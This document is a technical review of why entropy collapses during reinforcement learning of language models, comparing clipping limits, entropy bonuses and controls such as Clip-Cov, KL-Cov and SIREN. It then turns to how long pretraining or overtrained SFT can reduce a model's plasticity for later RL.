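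One explanation for the drop in randomness is that the policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely. A positive advantage makes the sampled token even more likely, while a negative advantage moves probability from it to the alternatives.

But sampling frequency alone cannot explain the fall in entropy. If training gives every sampled token the same positive advantage, whether or not it helped, the expected change in entropy in the three-token example is zero. An ordinary policy-gradient step lowers entropy by 0.097η when the policy samples the first token, and raises it by 0.407η for the second and 0.334η for the third. The policy samples the first token so often that its small decreases cancel the larger increases from the other two.

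Entropy moves steadily in one direction only if something upsets this balance. Under the covariance formula, a correlation between probability and reward does so. But the formula doesn't easily explain why training on negative advantages alone raised entropy so much. If wrong answers tend to be less likely, suppressing them should lower entropy. Clipping may have contributed to the rise, because its lower limit protects unlikely tokens from being suppressed.

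*UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) attributes the fall in entropy more narrowly to training on tokens that the model has already mastered, defined as tokens in correct answers to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.99. In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, entropy gradually fell during ordinary training and rose when the researchers left the mastered tokens out of the update. Clipping cannot explain this result, because their method set every probability ratio to 1.

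Du and colleagues conclude that overtraining on mastered tokens causes the collapse in entropy. Their experiment shows that these tokens matter, but the balance between common and rare tokens suggests a simpler explanation. Leaving out the most likely tokens removes many small losses of entropy and keeps the large gains from unlikely ones, so entropy should rise even if the model had not overfitted.

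### How the two clipping limits affect entropy

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two usual clipping limits have opposite effects on entropy. The lower limit, 0.8 times a token's old probability, increases entropy, while the upper limit, 1.2 times the old probability, decreases it.

Both limits mainly affect unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.90 can never reach the upper limit, since 1.2 times 0.90 is more than 1, but a token at 0.001 reaches it at 0.0012. When such an unlikely token appears in a correct answer, the upper limit restricts an increase that would have made the policy more random, so entropy ends up lower. When it appears in a wrong answer, the lower limit stops the update from pushing its probability much below 0.0008, which keeps the token available as an alternative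 and keeps entropy higher.

Park and colleagues replaced the reward with a coin flip to separate these effects from learning. An answer's advantage then doesn't depend on its content, so the reward's contribution averages to zero and only the clipping terms remain. With both limits at their usual settings, the entropy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still fell. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy, and loosening the lower one reduced it. Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards, and in the Qwen model when the random rewards were drawn from other distributions.

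Training a model with meaningless rewards can still make it more confident. Based on this test, Park and colleagues suggest that this is the main effect of such training in experiments where models seem to improve.

Their theory covers simplified updates, so they also tested one step of real training. They copied a 3-billion-parameter model and its full optimizer state after the first update on a batch. The copies then made the same second update with neither limit, one of them, or both. On average, the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. The upper limit's larger effect is consistent with the fall in entropy under random rewards with symmetrical limits.

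Clipping is still only part of the cause. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under real ones, although the two runs used models of different sizes. Jin and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. Their model's entropy started at about 0.37 and ended at 0.018 with standard GRPO and 0.067 without any clipping. It ended at 0.539 when they loosened only the upper limit, a technique known as clip-higher, and at 0.016 when they loosened only the lower limit. The reward signal alone was therefore enough to reduce entropy substantially, and the standard limits reduced it further.

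The number of updates per batch also matters, because clipping has no effect on the first update. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, entropy ended at 0.118 with one update per batch and at 0.023 with two. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise found that entropy falls faster with more gradient steps per batch and with older data. But when Jin and colleagues loosened the upper limit so that entropy rose, extra updates made it rise faster.

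Training data also affects how much entropy falls. Jin and colleagues found that models trained on smaller sets of problems ended with lower entropy. Sets of similar problems usually lowered entropy further than random sets of the same size. Entropy also fell more on prompts from the training domain than on other prompts.

### What robots and language models share

The covariance formula also applies to a simulated robot. For one torque drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, entropy equals log σ plus a constant, so losing entropy simply means that the curve becomes narrower. Let z = (a − μ)/σ be the distance of the sampled torque from the mean. Then

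log π(a) + H = (1 − z²)/2

and a natural-gradient update changes the entropy by

Δ log σ = −η · Cov(log π(a), A(a))

This is the same expression as for tokens. If torques close to the mean do better than torques further away, the robot explores less.

*PPO-CMA* (Hämäläinen, Babadi and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can happen too early. In a toy problem with two action dimensions, the reward was minus the squared distance from the best action. PPO narrowed its exploration well before it reached the best action, and its progress slowed. The formula suggests why. For this reward, the covariance in each dimension is σ² wherever the mean is, so the policy gradient narrows the curve even when the mean is far from the best action. This was also a practical concern. Hämäläinen and colleagues note that the most impressive robot results in the original PPO paper used a hand-tuned schedule for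 the noise instead of learning it.

Entropy collapse has the same basic cause in both settings, and it can happen without a critic or a replay buffer. Pretraining changes the starting point. An Atari agent usually begins with nearly equal probabilities for all its actions, so their log-probabilities are nearly equal too and the covariance is close to zero whatever the rewards are. Entropy can fall quickly only after training has made some actions more likely than others. A pretrained language model already has strong preferences, many of them correct, so its entropy can fall from the first updates. SFT may have sharpened those preferences further before RL begins.

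The clipping effect depends even more on a peaked policy, and the policy became more peaked during training in the 3-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues examined. One token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before RL and at 92% after 360 steps. For comparison, they gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model random weights, which made its policy almost uniform, and trained it on random rewards. Clipping almost never occurred with limits of 0.2, so they tightened the limits to 0.02. Entropy then varied by only about 0.00005 over 30 passes through the data. This supports their account, though a nearly uniform policy would show almost no change in entropy after any small update.

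The shape of the policy also affects how well an entropy bonus can counter the loss of randomness. For a bell curve, the bonus pushes log σ upward with the same force however narrow or wide the curve is, which can make the curve too wide. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated leg with 80 muscles to walk. They sampled each muscle command from a bell curve, then limited it to a fixed range. With a standard bonus, 71% of the commands ended up near the limits of that range, compared with 30% without a bonus.

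For a choice among tokens, the push from an entropy bonus depends on the current probabilities and fades as the policy becomes certain. Suppose only two tokens are possible. When the more likely one has a probability of 99%, the entropy gradient on its logit is about −0.045. At 99.99% it is about −0.0009, roughly fifty times weaker. A bonus that could have slowed the collapse in entropy early on may therefore be too weak to reverse it later.

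## Does lost randomness stop learning, and which controls help?

If a problem has one best answer, a policy that maximizes reward gives it every time, so entropy, the randomness of the model's answers, should fall as the model learns. Researchers disagree about whether it falls too soon. Some think the model trades entropy for accuracy, and expect learning to stop when entropy runs out. Others think entropy falls because the model has learned, and that the fall can be harmless.

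The view of entropy as fuel builds on the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted between entropy and accuracy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library that gives their full results, attributes the ceiling on performance to "entropy exhaustion". This mechanism is plausible because GRPO has nothing to learn from a group of nearly identical answers. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a 32-billion-parameter model, describes such groups in runs where entropy had collapsed.

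Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with GRPO, DAPO and two related algorithms, and with modified versions that hold entropy near a target. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse with the algorithms that lost entropy early than with those that kept it steady. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps had nearly the same accuracy. They conclude that a model needs randomness throughout training, and that the amount left at the end matters less.

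They also found that test accuracy rises with a model's total entropy up to each checkpoint. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between algorithms. Entropy is never negative, so the total can only grow during a run, and accuracy usually grows too.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, show how entropy could fall without any loss of useful variety. The average that developers monitor is a mixture:

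H = p · H_correct + (1 − p) · H_wrong

where p is the share of correct answers, and H_correct and H_wrong are the average token entropies of correct and wrong answers. In their models, wrong answers generally had higher entropy than correct ones, even when they compared answers to the same questions. Suppose the two entropies are 0.3 for correct answers and 0.5 for wrong ones. A model that improves from 40% to 70% correct then lowers its average entropy from 0.42 to 0.36, although both kinds of answer are as varied as before.

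### Why the usual entropy bonus misfires

The entropy bonus from deep RL is the obvious remedy if lost randomness is the problem. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried it on a math model with 7 billion parameters. A coefficient of 0.001 caused no trouble, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same value for its baseline. At 0.005, entropy exploded within 40 steps. The model's probabilities for the first token became nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and its answers turned into meaningless strings. The PPO paper used 0.01 on Atari, although rewards there have a different scale.

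Jiang and colleagues blame the size of the vocabulary and the length of the answers. Suppose a model is certain of the next token, and training moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. Giving all of it to one plausible alternative raises entropy by 0.056. Spreading it evenly over 100,000 tokens raises entropy by 0.171, so an entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over mostly nonsensical tokens three times as much as moving it to a plausible one. With the 18 actions of an Atari game, the same spread would add only 0.084, and all of those actions are valid.

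The damage grows with the length of the answer. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance of containing no nonsense tokens. Jiang and colleagues suggest that each nonsense token also makes the model's later predictions less certain, which makes more nonsense likely.

Even without an explosion, the plain bonus made little difference in their tests. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 44.5% with it and 44.2% without it.

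Their alternative, SIREN, restricts where the bonus applies. It computes entropy only over the likeliest tokens, taking the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, so nonsense tokens earn nothing. It also acts only at the positions where the model is most uncertain. These are often words such as "To" or "Then", which determine where the reasoning goes next. Finally, SIREN replaces the reward for higher entropy with a penalty for leaving the starting level:

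penalty = β (H̄ − H₀)²

Here H̄ is the average entropy at the selected positions, H₀ is its value before training, and β sets the penalty's strength. If entropy rises too far, the penalty pushes it down.

SIREN raised average accuracy to 46.1%. The gain was larger with majority voting over several answers, where SIREN scored 54.6% and the plain bonus scored 49.2%. Much of that gain came from AIME, a math competition with 30 problems a year. SIREN solved two more problems than the next-best method on each of the 2024 and 2025 sets.

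A simpler form of feedback can also hold entropy steady. Jin and colleagues used a bonus that applies only when entropy is below a target. Its coefficient grows by a fixed amount at each step while entropy is too low, then shrinks once entropy recovers. With the target set to the model's starting entropy of 0.37, average math accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for plain GRPO. An entropy bonus can therefore work in a language model if something limits it, but this version improved accuracy very little.

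### Controls made for language models

Clip-higher, the most widely used control, comes from *DAPO*. It raises only the upper clipping limit, which mainly restricts how much unlikely tokens can gain probability. *DAPO* reports that the tokens that hit this limit had an average probability below 0.2. It keeps the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

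The team added its techniques one at a time and tracked the score on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit raised the score to 36%, adding clip-higher raised it to 38%, and the complete recipe reached 50%. The largest gain, eight points, came later, from replacing questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. Clip-higher added only two of the 20 points, though later techniques may have benefited from the extra variety it produced.

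Clip-higher has no target for entropy, so entropy can drift upward. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), the entropy of a 14-billion-parameter model rose gradually throughout training with DAPO's clipping limits, and computing with 8-bit numbers made sudden surges more likely. Petrenko and colleagues propose adjusting the limits during training to keep entropy near a target.

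Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the two methods from Cui and colleagues, act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance between probability and advantage. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of these tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps them in but adds a KL penalty that limits how much their probabilities change. The table compares average accuracy in percent across three sets of experiments. The baseline is GRPO, except that Jiang and colleagues used a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

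| Method | verl: 32B model, AIME 2024 | verl: 32B model, seven benchmarks | verl: 7B model, seven benchmarks | Jin and colleagues: 7B math model, five benchmarks | Jiang and colleagues: 7B math model, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.8 | 45.8 | 38.6 | 45.0 | 44.2 |
| Clip-higher | 35.6 | 47.2 | 38.8 | 44.0 | – |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 50.3 | 40.4 | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 52.2 | 40.6 | 43.5 | 44.5 |

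The gains on the 32-billion-parameter model are large. Once GRPO's entropy had leveled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. Clip-higher came close to KL-Cov on AIME 2024 but gained much less across the seven benchmarks, partly because its score on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) fell from 84.2% to 77.2%.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov gained about two points, and most of that gain disappeared in the other two groups' experiments. Neither group trained a 32-billion-parameter model, so the only evidence for a large benefit is one comparison at that size. That benefit may be real, since larger models may have more good alternatives to lose, but none of the groups has shown this.

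It is also uncertain whether Clip-Cov works because it finds the right tokens. Jin and colleagues ran a control that dropped a few tokens with positive advantages at random. Its average accuracy was 44.9%, almost the same as Clip-Cov's, although its entropy ended much lower, at 0.06 compared with 0.21 for Clip-Cov. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared predicted and actual changes in token entropy during GRPO training. The covariance estimate's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.05 with the actual changes. Their own formula, which also accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position, reached about 0.4. They use it to reduce the weight of tokens whose updates would change entropy most.

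Positive-advantage reweighting is less selective. Jin and colleagues had found that tokens in correct answers cause most of the fall in entropy, so they multiplied the loss on those tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. In the version with feedback, the weight starts at 0, rises by 0.05 at each step while entropy is above 0.2, and falls by 0.05 at each step while entropy is below 0.2. This kept entropy close to the 0.2 target and gave an average accuracy of 45.7%, the best of their runs but less than a percentage point above plain GRPO.

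Several methods give uncertain tokens larger advantages to encourage exploration, but this can backfire. Hao and colleagues found that once entropy had started to fall, two of these methods made it fall faster than plain GRPO did. Entropy changes most at uncertain positions, whether it is rising or falling, so larger advantages there speed up whichever change is already under way.

### Accuracy does not follow entropy

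Jin and colleagues also tested one of these methods, and their result weakens the fuel view. The method's entropy ended at 0.017, slightly below plain GRPO's, yet its average math accuracy of 45.5% was the second highest of 19 variants. Across all 19, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, while accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. The runs with the lowest and highest entropy did poorly, but they were trained only on positive or only on negative advantages, so they had also lost half of the learning signal.

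Preserving entropy can hurt performance outside the training domain. All these models were trained only on math. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, plain GRPO scored 12.4%. The score was 6.3% when Jin and colleagues held entropy at its starting level and 6.9% with the feedback version of reweighting. Accuracy on this benchmark was negatively correlated with entropy during training (−0.89).

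Yu and colleagues compared six methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the same 8,000 problems for each. The ranking by accuracy did not match the ranking by entropy. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks, 27.8%, but one of the lowest final entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and scored 23.4%. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, KL-Cov came first with 35.7%.

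The clearest counterexample to the fuel view is GTPO, a method that restrains entropy growth. It drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its two models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH-500 problems when always choosing the most likely token, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. A model can therefore maintain its accuracy with almost no randomness left, at least on problems like those it trained on.

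In the same comparison, the larger Clip-Cov model solved 60.8% of MATH-500 at step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000, and it never recovered. Its answers ran up to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues found that in most updates around the failure, GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from and Clip-Cov had no tokens to restrain, probably because nearly every answer was wrong. This explains why the model couldn't recover, but not what started the failure.

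Clip-Cov had a different result in *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes training a model to act as an agent. Earlier attempts to control entropy had failed. With Clip-Cov set to leave out 0.02% of tokens, entropy settled and then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64.

The rankings by Yu and colleagues are less certain because they trained each model only once and updated only a small set of added weights. Solving one more AIME problem raises the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points. The GTPO result is more reliable because the difference in entropy was large and the loss of accuracy was small.

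Restoring entropy also cannot replace missing training data. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, found that entropy fell much lower with 32 training problems than with 1,000. They added 384 general questions and rewarded answers whose pattern of entropy resembled that of answers to those questions. In the run they plotted, entropy rose to about the level seen with 1,000 problems. For a 4-billion-parameter model, physics accuracy rose from 42.6% to 47.0%, above the 44.6% from 1,000 problems. Medical accuracy rose only from 49.2% to 50.8%, while 1,000 problems gave 56.7%. Restored entropy may help a model use what it already knows, but medical questions probably also require facts that 32 examples don't supply.

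### Long runs with simple recipes

The simple JustRL recipe trained a model for 4,380 steps without stalling, which is evidence against the idea that learning stops when a limited supply of entropy runs out. He and colleagues repeated the result with a second model, which trained for 3,440 steps with the same settings and averaged 64.3% on nine math benchmarks. But the recipe includes clip-higher, which they classify as entropy control.

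He and colleagues' variations on the recipe are more informative. Adding a penalty for long answers lowered entropy and reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 by five points. When they also switched to a more lenient answer checker, entropy stayed in the same range but accuracy leveled off another five points lower, at 45%. They attribute the harm from the length penalty to lost exploration. That may be right, but entropy cannot explain the second drop.

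Much larger experiments support the same conclusion. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL recipes. Entropy declined overall in every experiment where they tracked it, whether they changed the batch size, answer length, number of tasks or model size. Their recipe, ScaleRL, still kept improving an 8-billion-parameter model over 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

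Khatri and colleagues also compared runs with 768 and 2,048 answers per batch. Entropy was nearly identical at each step, but the larger batch gave much better results on separate test problems. They conclude that entropy does not reliably predict performance. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of entropy, however, because the model with the larger batch had learned from 2.7 times as many answers by any given step and could have made better use of the same entropy.

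ScaleRL also uses some entropy control. Its starting recipe included clip-higher. The final recipe uses a different loss, CISPO, which caps each token's weight in an update but never drops the token, so unlikely tokens can keep gaining probability after they reach the cap. Cui and colleagues' runs, which leveled off within 2,400 gradient steps, come closer to training without entropy control.

### Overconfidence and fewer distinct answers

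Low entropy has effects that accuracy doesn't measure. Before GRPO training, the math model that Jin and colleagues used gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right.

Jin and colleagues then varied the entropy bonus. Both problems were worst with a negative coefficient, which penalizes randomness, and became milder with plain GRPO, then with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002. Because they set the coefficient themselves, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between finished models would be. Part of the result follows from the definition of entropy, since a model with low entropy gives high probabilities to the tokens it samples and is therefore bound to look confident. The narrower gap between right and wrong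 answers does not follow from the definition, and it matters more to anyone who uses a model's probabilities to decide which answers to trust.

Jin and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between entropy and the diversity of responses during training. But responses can differ in wording and still use the same method, so Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by their mathematical strategy. They counted strategies as exp(H), where H is the entropy of the distribution over strategies. Two equally common strategies give a count of 2, but if one of them accounts for 90% of the solutions, the count drops to about 1.4.

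All 12 trained models in the comparison had fewer effective strategies than the model they started from, with losses ranging from almost nothing to 16%. GTPO lost the most at both model sizes, and it also solved fewer problems within 64 attempts than the untrained models did. Its near-zero entropy therefore reduced variety without hurting its single answers. A developer who needs one reliable answer can accept much lower entropy than one who plans to sample many answers and pick the best, or to continue training on harder problems.

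### How to separate cause from by-product

Every control described so far changes something besides entropy, so better accuracy after using one does not show that the change in entropy caused the improvement. Clip-higher also lets a model learn rare correct tokens faster, which could raise accuracy even if entropy had no effect. Reweighting also changes how much the model learns from its successes.

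A cleaner test would lower entropy without teaching the model anything about the task. The random-reward experiments by Park and colleagues suggest how, since clipping alone can change entropy when a coin flip decides the reward. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same prompts with coin-flip rewards, using the usual clipping limits for one so that its entropy falls, and adjusting the limits for the other to keep its entropy steady. They would then train both copies on real rewards with identical settings, making only one update per batch so that clipping has no effect.

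If the low-entropy copy then learned less, lost randomness would be a cause of the stall. If both copies learned equally well, the usual fall in entropy would look more like a by-product. Even random rewards move the weights, so researchers would have to check that the two copies had moved about equally far from the original model. They would also need several repeats, because when Khatri and colleagues ran the same recipe three times, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 percentage points, more than many of the gains reported for entropy controls on smaller models.

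A further experiment could divide all of the low-entropy copy's logits by the same number above 1, which makes its choices more random without changing their order. If this restored learning, the model would still have had good alternatives but sampled them too rarely. If it did not, training would have damaged the ranking of alternatives, and more randomness alone would not restore it.

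## Can earlier training leave a model hard to improve with reinforcement learning?

Varied answers give a model something to learn from, but the network must also be plastic enough to change in response. Losing this plasticity is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. Both pretraining and SFT could reduce a language model's plasticity before its first RL update.

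### How researchers found plasticity loss

The clearest demonstration comes from image recognition. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy means the networks became worse at learning. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, some did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and others did worse.

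The same thing happened to a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk with PPO. It improved for about 3 million timesteps, then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. PPO has no replay buffer, so repeated training on old data cannot be the only cause. The robot kept improving for all 50 million timesteps when Dohare and colleagues added a small penalty on large weights and continual backpropagation. Continual backpropagation gives a tiny share of the least-used neurons new random weights. The researchers warn that RL results are harder to interpret than results on images, because an agent that learns badly also collects less informative data.

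Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the damage inside the network. They scored each neuron by its average activity relative to its layer:

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / ( (1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)| )

Here hᵢ(x) is the output of neuron i for input x, E is the average over inputs, and H is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a dormant neuron is at most a tenth as active as the layer's average neuron. In DQN agents playing Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training.

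To find out why neurons go dormant, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier with fixed labels and saw the number of dormant neurons fall. When they shuffled the labels during training, the number rose. Dormant neurons also built up in a DQN agent that learned from a fixed dataset, but not when its prediction targets were fixed as well. They conclude that moving targets are the main cause. DQN's targets move because they depend on the network's own changing value predictions. In SFT, the targets don't move because the example answers are the same on every pass.

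Removing the dormant neurons did not hurt the agent's play. But when a network with many dormant neurons was trained to imitate a stronger agent, it did worse than a network that started from random weights.

### Why no single measure is plasticity itself

The direct way to measure plasticity is to copy the network, train the copy on something new and see how well it learns. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, define the plasticity of weights θ as

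P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ*)]

where θ* is the set of weights after a fixed amount of training on a new task, ℓ is the remaining loss, E is the average over many such tasks, and b is the loss of a simple baseline. Their new tasks were to match random functions within 2,000 training steps.

This takes a lot of compute, so researchers often track simpler quantities, such as the share of dormant neurons, the sizes of the weights and gradients, and the effective rank. The effective rank counts how many independent directions a layer's outputs use. Dohare and colleagues compute it as the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99% of the total. Each singular value measures how much the outputs vary in one direction. If the values are 90, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the effective rank is 2, even though the layer has four directions available.

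Lyle and colleagues compared four measures with measured plasticity in 128 DQN agents: weight size, number of inactive neurons, feature rank and weight rank. Each measure correlated positively with plasticity in some learning problems and negatively in others. For example, larger weights went with more plasticity loss when the agents' inputs were photographs of objects, but with slightly less when the inputs were handwritten digits. These measures can serve as warning signs, but changing one will not necessarily restore learning.

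Gradient size is just as ambiguous. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradients should shrink in value-based RL with a replay buffer. After k episodes, the newest episode makes up 1/k of the buffer, so it contributes less and less to each update. By that account, small gradients are a sign of trouble, but the overtrained language model described below had unusually large ones.

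Lyle and colleagues found that older networks learned new tasks more slowly but did not get stuck at a high loss. They attribute this to a sharper loss landscape, in which a small change in the weights changes the loss a lot. Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, instead attribute reduced plasticity to there being fewer directions in which the loss curves at all.

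A network's loss of plasticity, or ability to learn, may have no single cause. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) identified several causes that work independently, so fixing one leaves the others in place. Neurons can become inactive or start to act like simple linear functions, weights can grow too large, and training on large target values can slow later learning even if the data never changes. The most effective remedy in the study combined layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard range, with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Most language models already use both, so any plasticity they lose is lost despite that remedy.

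The 2024 paper counts a network as having lost plasticity if it learns less effectively than a randomly initialized one. That standard is of little use for language models, because even a badly overtrained model will learn math faster than a randomly initialized one. Researchers therefore compare a model with an earlier version of itself or with one trained differently. Many compare only the scores after further training, which depend on what each model already knew as well as how well it learned.

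### Plasticity loss in pretraining

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* comes closest to measuring this directly. In it, researchers at the company Zyphra trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how fast the copy's loss fell. They reset the optimizer at the start of each task, which rules out stale optimizer statistics as the cause of any slowdown.

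At first, practice on other languages made most models faster at learning Vietnamese. The largest improved by more than 1.5%. Eventually, every model became slower again. The turning point came after about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

languages' worth of training, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the turning point by only about 77%. For 1 billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion. Developers already train beyond that, since Llama-3-8B saw 15 trillion tokens.

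That does not mean Llama-3-8B was hard to train further, since the 7-billion-parameter estimate extrapolates to a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment. A model also learns best at the turning point, and slightly past it can still learn faster than it did early on. The 27-million-parameter model learned more slowly than in its first cycle only after 320 billion tokens, or 475 billion when the researchers mixed all eight languages together from the start. Sudden changes of data therefore make a model lose its ability to learn sooner.

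The usual warning signs failed to track the decline in learning here too. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles after learning had begun to slow. In the 12-million-parameter model, the share of dormant neurons stopped rising after the fifth cycle, although learning kept getting worse.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in a 1-billion-parameter model. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such drop when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results fit the Zyphra formula.

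But the mechanism seems different. Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, and the noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning also damaged those models more. Longer pretraining had made them lose more of their old knowledge whenever their weights changed. This is closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn, although it also lowers the final score.

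Weight decay during pretraining may help. With the AdamW optimizer, each step subtracts γλθ from the weights θ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, 0.1 by default. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) varied λ in models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. On the reasoning tasks, the best λ was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140.

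Developers might miss this if they choose a base model by its pretraining loss. For the 140-token model, that loss was lowest at the default of 0.1 (2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0), but both of the models with higher loss did better after fine-tuning.

Han and colleagues found that stronger decay reduced overfitting to the pretraining data and made information such as a text's topic easier to read from the model's internal activations. Having this information more accessible would help fine-tuning even if the network were no better at adapting, because the model would start with more useful features. Stronger decay also roughly halved the rank of some attention matrices, and some deep RL researchers consider falling rank a cause of plasticity loss.

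None of these three studies used RL after pretraining. They make it plausible that very long pretraining could limit what RL achieves, but the size of that effect is unknown.

### Two or 32 passes of SFT

*When RL Fails after SFT* tests RL on a moderate model (2 passes of SFT) and an overtrained one (32 passes). Liu and colleagues started from EvoLM-4B, whose pretraining data did not include the test questions. They ran SFT on 100,000 math examples, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay to avoid limiting the effects of overtraining.

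The overtrained model learned the examples almost perfectly, with a training loss of 0.002, compared with 0.111 for the moderate model. Its entropy was also lower, at 0.024 compared with 0.184. Its single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was slightly higher, at 15.8% compared with 15.2%. But it had lost coverage before RL began, since it solved 27.0% of the problems when given several attempts at each, while the moderate model solved 30.5%.

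Both models then went through the same GRPO training, with eight answers per question. The table gives average scores in percent. The overall score gives equal weight to five math benchmarks and three benchmarks in other subjects.

| Starting model | Overall before RL | Overall after RL | Gain | Math after RL | Other subjects after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
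| Overtrained SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| Overtrained, with a modified SFT loss | 8.5 | 15.2 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| Overtrained, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 15.3 |

The difference in math scores after RL came mainly from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, where the overtrained model scored 45.2% and the moderate model scored 51.6%.

During RL, the overtrained model had much larger gradients, but its weights moved less. Liu and colleagues describe this as a paradox and attribute it to a sharp loss landscape. The optimizer makes it less surprising. Adam-type optimizers take steps proportional to

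m / √v

where m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. If every gradient doubles, m and √v both double and the step stays the same. If successive gradients point in conflicting directions, they cancel out in m but not in v, and the step shrinks. Large gradients with little movement may therefore mean that the updates were working against each other. Lyle and colleagues saw similar interference between batches in DQN agents that had lost plasticity.

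### The repair and what it restores

Liu and colleagues repair the overtrained model in two steps before RL. The first averages its weights with those of the base model, meaning EvoLM-4B before SFT:

θ_fused = α θ_overtrained + (1 − α) θ_base

With α = 0.5, this halves every change that SFT made. In continual learning, *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) had already proposed pulling weights back toward their random initial values, based on the observation that freshly initialized networks learn well. Liu and colleagues instead move the weights back toward their pretrained values.

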